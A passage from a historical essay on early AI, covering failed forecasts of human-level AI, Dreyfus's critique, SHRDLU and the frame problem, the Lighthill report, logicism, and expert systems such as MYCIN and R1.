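As Armstrong and colleagues reconstruct their reasoning, the proposers had repeatedly taken a complicated problem, built a simple model of part of it and improved the model until it was useful, and intelligence looked like another problem of that sort. Computers were already doing long calculations that only highly trained people had been able to do, and there was no reason yet to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. The proposers had ranked tasks by how hard people find them, and researchers only later noticed that this ranking was wrong for machines. Abstract reasoning takes a machine relatively little computation, while seeing and moving, which people do without effort, take a great deal, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox.

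Chess encouraged the same error. Many early researchers believed that a few general principles underlay all intelligent behaviour and that chess was as good a place as any to find them, according to a 1983 account that Muehlhauser quotes. Anyone who believed this would think a decent chess program was a large part of the way to other intelligent behaviour.

There were reasons for doubt even in 1955. Rochester's machine, the IBM 701, had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. Expecting such machines to match a brain meant assuming that most of what the brain does is waste. Armstrong and colleagues call this assumption neither obviously wrong nor obviously right at the time. A reader of their *AI prediction case study 1* (2013), an online version of the Dartmouth study, objected on more practical grounds that the proposal stated a scope, a staff and a schedule, so it should be compared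 with other ambitious research projects, whose planners tend to fit their estimates to the money and time available.

Not everyone in the field was as confident as its best-known members. In a panel discussion in 1961, Shannon put himself near the middle of the range of opinion and said that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success". At the same event, Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "Will I live so long?" In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date, so the field was probably less optimistic than the famous forecasts suggest.

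### What 95 forecasts have in common

Armstrong and colleagues also used a database of 257 predictions about AI published between 1950 and 2012, compiled by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) was 26 years for experts' forecasts and 27 for non-experts'. Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence of a difference between the two groups.

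The figures alone do not fully support that conclusion, because two groups can be equally scattered around different averages. But the experts' dates varied so widely that someone who consulted one expert instead of another could easily have gotten a date a generation earlier or later.

More than a third of all the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing, and forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern as the rest. The mathematician I. J. Good twice made a guess in this range. In 1962 he guessed that machines would bring an explosion in science by 1978, which was 16 years away. In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away.

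Armstrong and colleagues found this poor record unsurprising. Studies of expert judgement suggest that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and people who forecast human-level AI get almost no feedback. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished "grind", where more effort reliably brings the goal closer, from insight, which requires a new idea. Managers can often schedule grind, but nobody could predict when an insight such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the paper's example, would come.

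The database provides less evidence about symbolic AI than one might expect from its size. Muehlhauser examined a version with 65 individual forecasts and found only five by the earliest AI scientists. About 70 per cent of the forecasts came from three groups: those scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Forecasters who talk to one another do not make independent forecasts, and the compilers probably found it easiest to find forecasts by people they already knew of.

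### Dreyfus's critique of 1965

Hubert Dreyfus compared the forecasts with results long before most of them were due. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to assess its AI programme (Brey 2001). In the resulting report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) attacked the whole field at length. He reported early success followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving and translation, and no easy successes even at the start in pattern recognition.

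Dreyfus wrote that calling early AI results progress towards human intelligence was like climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. Some of his examples are damning. Five US government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation in ten years, and still no program could reliably choose the right word from context. In 1957 one researcher expected a machine that could read a whole page at a glance within about two years. By 1959 the best estimates were another five years, and in 1963 a leading specialist saw no versatile reader in the foreseeable future. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves.

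Dreyfus also tried to explain the failures. He argued that people have three abilities that programs lacked: they use things at the edge of their attention, they tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and they tolerate ambiguity. His strongest example is a chess player thinking aloud, who first notices that an opposing rook is undefended and only then works through possible moves. Simon thought that working through moves was the whole process. Dreyfus asked how the player came to look at the rook and why, if a rapid unconscious search had found it, the player would then switch to a slow conscious one.

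From this he classified tasks by how well computers could handle them. He thought they could manage rote association and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, logic and draughts, but could make only slight progress with complex formal problems, including chess, and none with everyday activities such as ordinary language. This was a very good account of what researchers could do with hand-written rules. Armstrong and colleagues judge that Dreyfus was often right and for the right reasons, especially about ambiguity. Muehlhauser, who began the report with low expectations, reached much the same view.

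One reader of Armstrong and colleagues' *AI prediction case study 2* (2013) compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock, because someone who always answers "no" will be right about most bold forecasts without knowing anything. That is a fair criticism of his record of correct predictions, but not of his explanation, which identified in advance the kinds of task where programs would struggle.

AI researchers mostly ignored or scorned Dreyfus. He was an outsider who had compared them to alchemists and accused Simon of hiding bad results. In a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) called the accusations unfounded and Dreyfus's facts "almost always wrong". He also complained that Dreyfus relied on old papers from anthologies and had missed recent progress. After Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, Papert arranged a game between him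 and a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost.

The memo contains better arguments than that one. Papert objected that whenever a particular algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem was unsolvable. Dreyfus didn't ask whether a computer a thousand or a million times larger might succeed, and Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Papert also pointed out that our impression of how we think doesn't tell us how a machine must work to get the same result.

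Deep Blue confirmed all three objections. Dreyfus may well have been right that grandmasters sense where to look, but a machine could beat the best of them by what he called counting out. Dreyfus and Papert were both partly right about translation and vision. Researchers needed far larger computers, as Papert had suggested they might, but also methods quite unlike those Dreyfus had criticized.

Dreyfus clearly overreached in blaming the digital computer. He wrote that the boundary of what it could do "is near", and that informal thinking would have to wait for non-digital machines. Muehlhauser takes him to mean only digital computers running symbolic programs, and some passages in Dreyfus's report support that reading. But in a 1967 article, which Papert quotes, Dreyfus says outright that a digital computer cannot produce intelligent behaviour.

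Dreyfus drew support from Shannon, who had suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine in which only groups of components, not individual ones, have simple functions. This is close to a description of a trained neural network, which engineers eventually built by simulating it on ordinary digital computers. Every step in such a simulation is as discrete and determinate as Dreyfus said computer operations were, yet language models handle ambiguous sentences well. Dreyfus had attributed the trouble to the hardware, but his objections applied to a way of writing programs.

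### What a missed date tests

Behind each of the dated forecasts lay an argument of roughly this form:

the method can do the task + the task needs a certain amount of work, knowledge and computing + that amount will be available by year Y → a machine does the task by year Y

A missed date is good evidence that the forecaster misjudged the task's difficulty, since nobody could measure how much a task needed before someone had done it. It is much weaker evidence about the method.

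Simon gave no probabilities, but by the earlier calculation, someone who was 90 per cent sure that ten years would be enough if the method worked should have multiplied the odds against the method by ten in November 1967. That would have been a large step in the wrong direction for chess, where search went on to win, but a step in the right direction for translation, where researchers had also expected quick success from hand-written rules and learning later took over. Observers in 1967 saw much the same record in both fields, promising early programs followed by missed predictions, and could not have told from the missed dates which method would eventually succeed.

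Some forecasters also made claims about method, and these were easier to refute. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence" to reach programs that could find an important theorem and compose valued music. That was wrong whether or not the symbolic approach was sound, because decades of further work on programs and machines were needed.

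Dreyfus also read too much into this record, but in the opposite direction. He called recent AI research "a crucial experiment" that disconfirmed the assumption that all thinking can be broken down into discrete, determinate steps. But the programs had failed on tiny machines, with few rules and poor heuristics, and any of these limitations could have caused the failures. To test the method, a forecast would have had to specify such conditions in advance, for example by predicting how well a program would play chess if it examined no more than a hundred positions a move, about as many as Newell and Simon thought a grandmaster examines.

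## Why demonstrations in small artificial worlds did not grow

Researchers did not know how much memory or knowledge general intelligence needs, but they could make a program's world small enough that the program had enough of both. In the late 1960s a group at MIT began writing programs for microworlds, artificial settings with a few kinds of object and a few permitted actions. They hoped that methods which worked there would also work in larger settings. Their favourite microworld was the blocks world, a table with toy blocks on it. SHRDLU was the most admired program that worked in it.

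### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970, according to the project's page, *SHRDLU*. The user typed English sentences and watched a robot arm move blocks on a screen. The arm and the table were simulated, as *SHRDLU the Robot* explains, so the program never had to handle a blurred camera image or a slipping grip.

Within those limits the program could do a great deal. In the dialogue Winograd published, he told it to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, and it replied that it didn't know which one he meant. When he told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" in the box, the program correctly took "it" to mean the taller block. He defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program built one. When he asked why it had cleared off a cube, it gave its reason, then the reason for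 that, and finally answered that he had asked it to.

Winograd's 1971 dissertation, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, describes how the program combined grammar with knowledge of the table. For example, the command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings.

1. The parser tries "the blue pyramid on the block" as the description of a single object.
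2. The program turns that description into a small search routine and runs it on its record of the table, looking for a blue pyramid that rests on a block.
3. If it finds one, the box is the destination. If it doesn't, the parser backs up and tries "the blue pyramid" as the object and "on the block in the box" as the destination.
4. The verb then calls a procedure for putting one thing on another. This sets subgoals, such as clearing a space and grasping the pyramid, and the program keeps a record of them, which is how it can later explain its actions.

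SHRDLU parsed, reasoned, planned and remembered, while earlier programs had mostly done only one of these. Each ability helped the others, so SHRDLU seemed to answer the worry that AI was only a collection of unrelated tricks. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a symposium about public funding for AI in Britain, even the field's harshest critic called Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU exceptionally good. Some researchers had told him that it restored their optimism about AI as a whole.

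Winograd himself became much less impressed with SHRDLU. In a 1991 oral-history interview, he said he had worked through its famous dialogue line by line. The program would probably answer a stranger's question that was close in form and content to one of his, but nobody had tried to make it usable by other people, because the pressure was for something to demonstrate. He thought this pressure had given AI a number of "Potemkin villages". *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which he wrote with Fernando Flores in 1986, went further and argued that programs of this kind can't understand language at all, because people rely on a shared background that no designer can fully spell out. The interview is good evidence about SHRDLU, but the limits of one program can't establish the book's far more general conclusion.

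### Why ten times the blocks is far more than ten times the work

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions. With b choices at each of d steps, there are b to the power d possible plans. If five blocks are standing on a table, each can go on top of any of the other four, which gives 20 possible moves. Fifty blocks give 2,450. If the number of choices stayed about the same at every step, there would be 64 million six-move plans for five blocks and about 2 × 10²⁰ for fifty, more than three trillion times as many. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

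Faster machines help little. With ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, help much more. A search of a million paths covers six steps with ten choices at each, but almost twenty if a heuristic can narrow the choices to two. But someone has to know which two to keep, and the programmer usually does when the world is a table of blocks.

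A second difficulty concerns what stays the same. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. Suppose such a program knows that a block is red, and then moves it. Nothing in logic guarantees that the block is still red afterwards, so the programmer has to add a statement to that effect:

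colour(x, c, s) → colour(x, c, result(move(x, y), s))

In words, if x has colour c in situation s, it still has colour c after x is moved onto y. In an example about making a telephone call, McCarthy and Hayes had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They called the need for such statements the frame problem. The number of statements is about the number of actions times the number of properties, less the few cases in which an action changes a property. With 20 actions and 50 properties, that is about 1,000 statements, and with 200 actions and 500 properties, it is about 100,000.

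SHRDLU avoided all this by keeping one list of current facts. When it moved a block, a procedure deleted the old position, added the new one and left the rest alone. That works as long as the programmer knows every effect of every action. Moving a block on Winograd's table changes little besides what rests on what, but moving a real kitchen table also moves the cups on it and may spill the coffee or block a door.

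A patient programmer could still write 100,000 statements, but nobody knows how many common sense would require, although the Cyc project later set out to write them down. In *The Naive Physics Perplex*, Davis (1998) considers a gardener who ties a plant to a stake to hold it up. Anyone who understands why this works can also say what would happen if the stake stood far from the plant or were made of string. Twenty such details, each either ordinary or odd, give about a million versions of the scene, and there is no reason to stop at twenty. As Davis points out, a programmer can prepare answers for a limited class of cases, and a demonstration contains only such a class.

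McCarthy came to a similar view in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), where he observed that common-sense reasoning has no clear boundary between the thing under consideration and the rest of the physical world. When people do draw a boundary, they use common-sense reasoning to draw it, so a program can't take it as given. In the blocks world, the programmer has already drawn the boundary, because everything that exists is on the table and nothing happens except what the arm does.

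### The Lighthill report and its critics

Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more applications for AI grants, and asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an independent opinion of the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain and mind. He thought the work in between, which he called "building robots" and which included programs like SHRDLU, had failed to connect the two.

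As a mathematician, he singled out one general cause of disappointment, the failure to recognize what the combinatorial explosion implied. A program that organizes its own knowledge has to consider ways of combining the items, and the number of combinations grows explosively as items are added. As evidence, he reported that in every area he examined, programs did well when programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, while general-purpose problem solvers disappointed.

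Lighthill devoted a postscript of his report to SHRDLU. He wrote that a large computer and very ingenious programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about a table top, and that the subject was so restricted that the program could resolve ambiguous sentences by proving theorems. Any extension to a much wider subject, he argued, "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion". The report caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

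McCarthy replied to Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to reduce it. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, added that AI would be a dull subject if machines could succeed by running huge searches. He did not think it mattered that people supplied the heuristics, because the purpose of the research was to find out how to express and use such knowledge. Nobody could yet tell how much heuristics would achieve, and he called Lighthill's pessimism on this "almost an act of faith".

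McCarthy's main complaint was that Lighthill had overlooked AI's own subject, the structure of information and of problem solving, regardless of who or what solves the problem. For example, experiments with chess programs had already shown that a program's strength depends more on which moves it examines than on how it scores positions, contrary to what researchers had assumed. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who also contributed to the symposium, largely agreed with Lighthill and doubted that there were many general principles about heuristics to discover.

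The argument from combinatorial explosion is sound against exhaustive search, as both sides accepted. But it can't show how far a good heuristic will cut the number of choices, which determines whether a search is feasible. It also assumes that a machine has to search through combinations of stored items. That is true of programs built like SHRDLU, but today's language models converse on almost any subject without doing so. Lighthill's postscript was right in its forecast about Winograd's methods, which nobody extended to open conversation. He was also right that a general-purpose program would not appear in the twentieth century, a conclusion he attributed to most students of the work.

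McCarthy ended his review by conceding some faults that Lighthill had missed. Much AI work, he wrote, had the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes a paper announcing it, without a coherent account of how the program works or which mechanisms made it succeed. Readers of such a paper cannot judge what else the program might do.

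### A program called UNDERSTAND

Three years later Drew McDermott, then a young researcher at MIT, described a related fault that can be found without waiting for a program to fail. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes a passage in which he says that a researcher who does this is begging the question "until proven innocent" and is likely to mislead a lot of people, starting with himself. McDermott suggested that the researcher call the main loop "G0034" instead, and then see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

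The test works on data as well as procedures. Many programs of the time stored knowledge as a network of labelled nodes, in which a link might record that happiness is a state of mind. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, recounts McDermott's advice to rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073 and see whether the programmer still admires the result. Someone who reads only that HAPPINESS is a G1073 can no longer fill in the meaning from the old label, and so notices how little the program contains.

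He also thought the General Problem Solver's name had caused needless excitement, and suggested calling it the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher. That name describes means-ends analysis fairly and would not have led anyone to expect a general intelligence. He mocked reports in which researchers admit they built "only a preliminary version" of the program they describe. Later researchers assume the problem is solved and don't return to it.

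SHRDLU partly passes this test. If someone renames BLOCK as G0051 throughout the program, the arm still picks up the right object on the screen, because the symbol is connected to procedures for finding and moving things. After Winograd told the program which blocks he owned, it could correctly list the ones in the box that were his. But if OWN is renamed G0052, all that remains is a relation between a person and some blocks. The program has no procedures for buying, lending or stealing, and could not have described what changes when a block gets a new owner. Both words look equally well understood in the published dialogue.

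Critics have kept using McDermott's complaint about misleading names, and have since applied it to alignment theory. A program's name is no reason to believe that it has an ability, but a misleading name doesn't show that the program lacks it.

### A logicist changes his mind

When McDermott wrote that paper, many who wanted to get beyond microworlds hoped to do so with logic. Their approach, called logicism, assumed that an intelligent program needs a lot of knowledge. Logicists therefore held that researchers should write down in formal logic what people know about the everyday world before deciding how a program would use it. The program could then deduce whatever it needed. McDermott held this position himself, as Reichgelt (1987) notes, until he attacked it in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987).

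His central objection was that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". Someone who finds an empty soda cup infers how it came to be empty, but the explanation is only likely and doesn't follow from the facts. Logicists proposed to fix this with non-monotonic logic, which lets a program draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it in light of new facts. This also seemed able to solve the frame problem, since all 1,000 statements could be replaced by a single default that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

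McDermott had just helped to test that promise. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) observed that hardly anyone had applied these logics to practical problems to see whether they gave the expected results. In their best-known example, someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. Any reader concludes that Fred dies. The logic, however, selects the history with the fewest exceptions to the default, and two histories tie with one exception each. In one, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In the other, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. The only conclusion that follows is that one or the other happened. Hanks and McDermott found the same problem whichever of the logics they used.

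This world was even smaller than Winograd's, but the method still failed there. McDermott gave up on writing the knowledge down first. According to Doyle's summary in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), McDermott thought researchers' only option was to start programming immediately.

The journal printed McDermott's paper with replies, and several respondents agreed with him or wanted him to go further. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes someone will find a flaw in the reasoning. Doyle accepted most of the critique but wanted to keep the practice of specifying a program before writing it, and to extend it to preferences and plans. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, thought McDermott had missed the worst problem, which is that real knowledge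 comes from many sources and contains contradictions. One respectable model may imply that a nuclear plant is safe on a given day and another that it isn't, and deduction offers no way to decide between them.

Small worlds also hide the difficulty of keeping statements consistent. An author can check twenty statements by reading them over, but 1,000 statements form 499,500 pairs, and some contradictions appear only when three or more statements are combined. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, pointed out that on the logicists' own theory of meaning, a single contradiction makes the whole store of knowledge meaningless. He still credited the logicists with getting the field to study what people know separately from the programs that use it.

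The defenders conceded the difficulties but disputed what followed from them. An unsigned 1986 draft in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI*, argues that the useful question is which inferences a machine *can* carry out by deduction. People could see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles long before geometry let them deduce it. Each such advance took many years of work, and the draft predicts that reducing everyday physics to deduction will take as long.

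McCarthy reported that his group had already produced two formalisms that handled Fred's death by giving priority to earlier events. He admitted that serious problems remained even in toy worlds. But he called logic "the only game in town", and said that the only way to beat the logicists was to find a different method that was much better and wasn't logic in disguise. That challenge was fair, and more specific than anything in Newell and Simon's lecture, but he didn't explain how to tell whether a method was logic in disguise.

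### Wind tunnels and table tops

Donald Michie, who founded the AI group at Edinburgh, had offered a good defence of small worlds in his answer to Lighthill. He wrote that robots and game-playing programs are equipment for testing theories, as wind tunnels are for testing aircraft designs. SHRDLU was an experiment in this sense. It tested Winograd's idea that a program can use knowledge of a subject to work out what a sentence means, and the idea worked, though it could have failed.

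Engineers can apply results from a model wing to a full-sized one because they know from aerodynamics which quantities have to match, and roughly how large the error will be if they don't. Michie admitted that the equivalent science for AI was at a primitive stage. Researchers had no theory of which features of a table of blocks had to match those of a kitchen, so nobody could tell how far Winograd's success extended.

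Lighthill praised automatic landing systems for aircraft as a case where ordinary engineering did better than AI. McCarthy replied that these systems had radio signals to fix the aircraft's position and a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. AI would be needed to land on an unprepared dirt strip, which might have cows or potholes on it. McCarthy's point also applies to SHRDLU, whose programmer, Winograd, had guaranteed it a clear table. Later attempts to extend programs like SHRDLU failed because of the features Winograd had left out, such as noisy images, unforeseen side effects and subjects without clear boundaries.

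Some researchers saw this at the time. Sutherland defended robots with real cameras, arguing that they stop researchers from relying on processing that people unknowingly do before giving a machine its input. He wrote that nobody had realized how messy most visual input is until programs had to work on raw pictures of three-dimensional scenes.

Researchers could also have tested whether the method could grow inside the microworld by going from ten blocks to twenty and then forty, adding things that spill or break, letting strangers type the sentences, and recording how much computing time and how many new rules each addition took. If the time and the number of new rules had stayed level from one addition to the next, that would have been evidence that the method could grow. A published dialogue gives the result for only one size of world, with questions chosen by the program's author. Microworlds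 nevertheless remained the normal way to study everyday physical reasoning. When Davis surveyed that work in 1998, researchers were still dividing the subject into small worlds, each with a narrow range of phenomena.

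## Expert systems and the claim that knowledge is what matters

Lighthill had noticed that programs did well when people gave them a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, had already based a research programme on the same observation, with the slogan "in the knowledge lies the power". He and Douglas Lenat later gave the name "knowledge principle" to the idea that a program needs to know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. The General Problem Solver had relied on its method of reasoning, but in its stronger form the knowledge principle is that competence comes mainly from the amount of specific knowledge a program holds, and much less from its method.

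Feigenbaum arrived at the principle through DENDRAL, which he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started in 1965. Chemists can study an unknown compound with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and records the masses of the fragments. They then have to work out the original molecule's structure. Lederberg had an algorithm for generating every structure that a chemical formula allows, but there are often far too many. Ten carbon and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 molecules, and 20 carbon and 42 hydrogen atoms can form 366,319.

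Chemists can skip most of these because they know how molecules break. A ketone, for example, has a carbon and an oxygen atom, with a combined mass of 28, between two other groups. The molecule tends to break on one side of this pair or the other, so the pair can stay with either group. The masses of the two fragments that include the pair therefore add up to the mass of the molecule plus 28. Butanone, for instance, has a mass of 72 and gives fragments of 43 and 57, which add up to 100. A program that finds two such fragments, and makes a few further checks, can ignore every candidate that isn't a ketone. Feigenbaum recalled that DENDRAL improved as his team added more of this knowledge.

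Programs of this kind became known as expert systems. Stefik, Birnbaum and colleagues (1982) explain that people also called them knowledge-based because their performance depends critically on experts' facts and rules of thumb. They also say researchers valued these systems as a "reality test". DENDRAL's users could compare its answers with real molecules, whereas Winograd could choose what happened on his table of blocks.

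### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

The most closely studied expert system was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and others built at Stanford in the 1970s. It advised doctors on treating blood infections and, later, meningitis. Doctors often have to choose drugs before a laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN had to work with incomplete evidence. DENDRAL's rules had been all-or-nothing, but the doctors on the MYCIN project kept using phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984).

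The team therefore gave nearly every rule a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how far the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. Two rules of the kind MYCIN used, in simplified form, are:

- If the bacteria are rod-shaped and do not hold the standard laboratory stain, and the patient's defences are weakened, then the organism is *Pseudomonas* (0.6).
- If the patient has a serious burn, then the organism is *Pseudomonas* (0.5).

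MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions to the questions it needed to ask, a method called backward chaining.

1. The program starts with the goal of identifying the organism, and collects the rules that have a conclusion about it, including these two.
2. It checks the conditions of the first rule. The shape and the stain are laboratory findings, so it asks the doctor for them.
3. No laboratory test reports that a patient's defences are weakened, but other rules can conclude it. The program makes this a new goal, finds a rule about drugs that suppress the immune system, and asks whether the patient is taking any.
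4. If the doctor says yes, the first rule applies and *Pseudomonas* gets 0.6.
5. The program then asks about burns. If the doctor says yes again, it combines the two certainty factors.

For two positive factors a and b, the result is a + b(1 − a). Here that is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half the gap between 0.6 and certainty. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, which can't exceed 1.

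When a conclusion depended on a chain of uncertain rules, MYCIN multiplied the rules' certainty factors. Three rules with factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 give 0.196. MYCIN treated anything at or below 0.2 as unknown, so this chain would have had no effect.

### What was ad hoc about the numbers

The team added the cutoff at 0.2 to stop the program from following weak leads and asking pointless questions, and it had no medical meaning. The factors were also hard to interpret. Some came from published statistics, such as how often each cause of meningitis occurs at different ages, but most combined a judgement of probability with one of how harmful a mistake would be. MYCIN's rule about burns suggested *Pseudomonas* and left out several other organisms that infect burned patients, because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A low factor could also mean that the rule's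 author had doubts about it.

The team also had to fix how the program combined evidence. At first, it added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring the total to 0.999, but a single contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, just below the cutoff. Around 1977 the team changed the formula so that the same evidence gives more than 0.99.

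Members of the project argued about the numbers by e-mail in February 1976. Victor Yu, a doctor who was writing the meningitis rules, had adjusted his factors until he found a scale that worked with the cutoff and the formula. Bill Clancey, then a student, objected that several pieces of weak evidence could add up to a conclusion even if a doctor would find the combination nonsensical. The doctor would want to know, for instance, why anyone had given this patient steroids. Jan Aikins doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a rule without damaging Yu's system, and she expected specialists elsewhere to disagree with Stanford's numbers.

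*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model* how to give them a consistent meaning. On this reading, a factor of 0.5 means the evidence is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and a factor of 0.6 means it is 2.5 times as likely. Bayes' rule multiplies these ratios to give 5, which corresponds to a factor of 0.8, the same result that MYCIN's formula gives.

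This works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman illustrates the problem with the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Suppose radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths, based on the same telephone interview. MYCIN's formula would treat the reports as three independent pieces of evidence. If one report warrants a certainty factor of 0.8, three would give 0.992, although the second and third add almost nothing.

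In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact numbers mattered. They rounded all the factors to coarser and coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. When they rounded to the nearest fifth, MYCIN's recommended treatment didn't change in any case. When they allowed only 0, 0.5, 1 and their negatives, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three.

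MYCIN was this robust partly because its chains of rules were short and a single rule often settled a conclusion. It also helped that one drug can work against many organisms and that MYCIN "plays it safe," in the words of UT Austin's *Sensitivity Analysis*, by treating for every organism above the cutoff. A program that had to name the single most likely organism would probably have been less robust. The result still fits the knowledge principle well. The arithmetic could be crude because the rules already connected the right findings with the right organisms.

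### MYCIN against the doctors

Those ten cases come from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). They were difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, picked by a doctor who didn't know MYCIN's methods. The researchers gave a written summary of each case to MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written each one or that a computer had written any.

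The judges found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the five faculty specialists and 62.5 per cent for the best of them. The patients' actual treatment got 57.5 per cent, the resident 45 and the student 30. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the study shows that it was about as good as the specialists on these cases but doesn't show that it was better.

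The judges also disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, which four of the judges would also have prescribed and the other four called unacceptable. A more objective check was whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified. MYCIN's drugs would have worked in all ten cases, and so would the drugs chosen by three faculty specialists and by the hospital's own doctors. But the hospital's doctors prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

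The other prescribers failed this check seven times, and five of those failures involved tuberculous meningitis. Yu and colleagues mention a subtle clue to tuberculosis, a week of headaches and other symptoms before the patient came to hospital. A busy doctor may not think of a rare disease, but MYCIN checked for it every time once someone had entered the rules.

This was much better evidence than a published dialogue with SHRDLU. The judges were independent and didn't know a program was involved, and the program could have lost. The main weakness of the test was its small number of cases. MYCIN also worked from written summaries, so a person had already examined the patient, decided what was worth recording and put it into words.

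MYCIN never entered routine use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) reported that it ran only in a research setting and needed further evaluation. After the successful 1979 study, Yu and colleagues still listed open questions, including whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what its legal implications were. *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980) points out that someone would also have had to keep updating the program as journals reported new uses and side effects of drugs. These are serious obstacles to using a program in a hospital, but not evidence that its advice was bad.

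### R1 at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, put an expert system into daily use. Its customers could choose the components of their VAX computers individually, and a typical system had about 90, so most orders were unique. Technical editors had to check each order for missing components and work out where everything went. DEC had tried and failed to automate this work with conventional programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, the critic of logicism) wrote R1, later called XCON, to do it.

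One of its rules covers fitting circuit boards into a cabinet. If the next board is of a certain type and has no panel space yet, and enough suitable slots are free, the program checks for panel space. In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott estimates that configuring a computer typically took 1,000 such steps, with an average of three options at each. That gives 3^1,000 possible paths, a number with 478 digits.

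R1 hardly searched. McDermott had expected to need some rules to propose arrangements and others to reject bad ones, but R1 could nearly always recognize the right next step and didn't have to backtrack. McDermott (1980) presents this as the main difference from earlier expert systems, which explored several hypotheses. R1 is probably the clearest case for the knowledge principle, because specific knowledge had largely replaced search.

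The amount of knowledge grew as follows, according to McDermott, Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, and later work at DEC:

| Date | Rules | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Complete rewrite removed redundant rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | New abilities, and repairs after errors |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Covered all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
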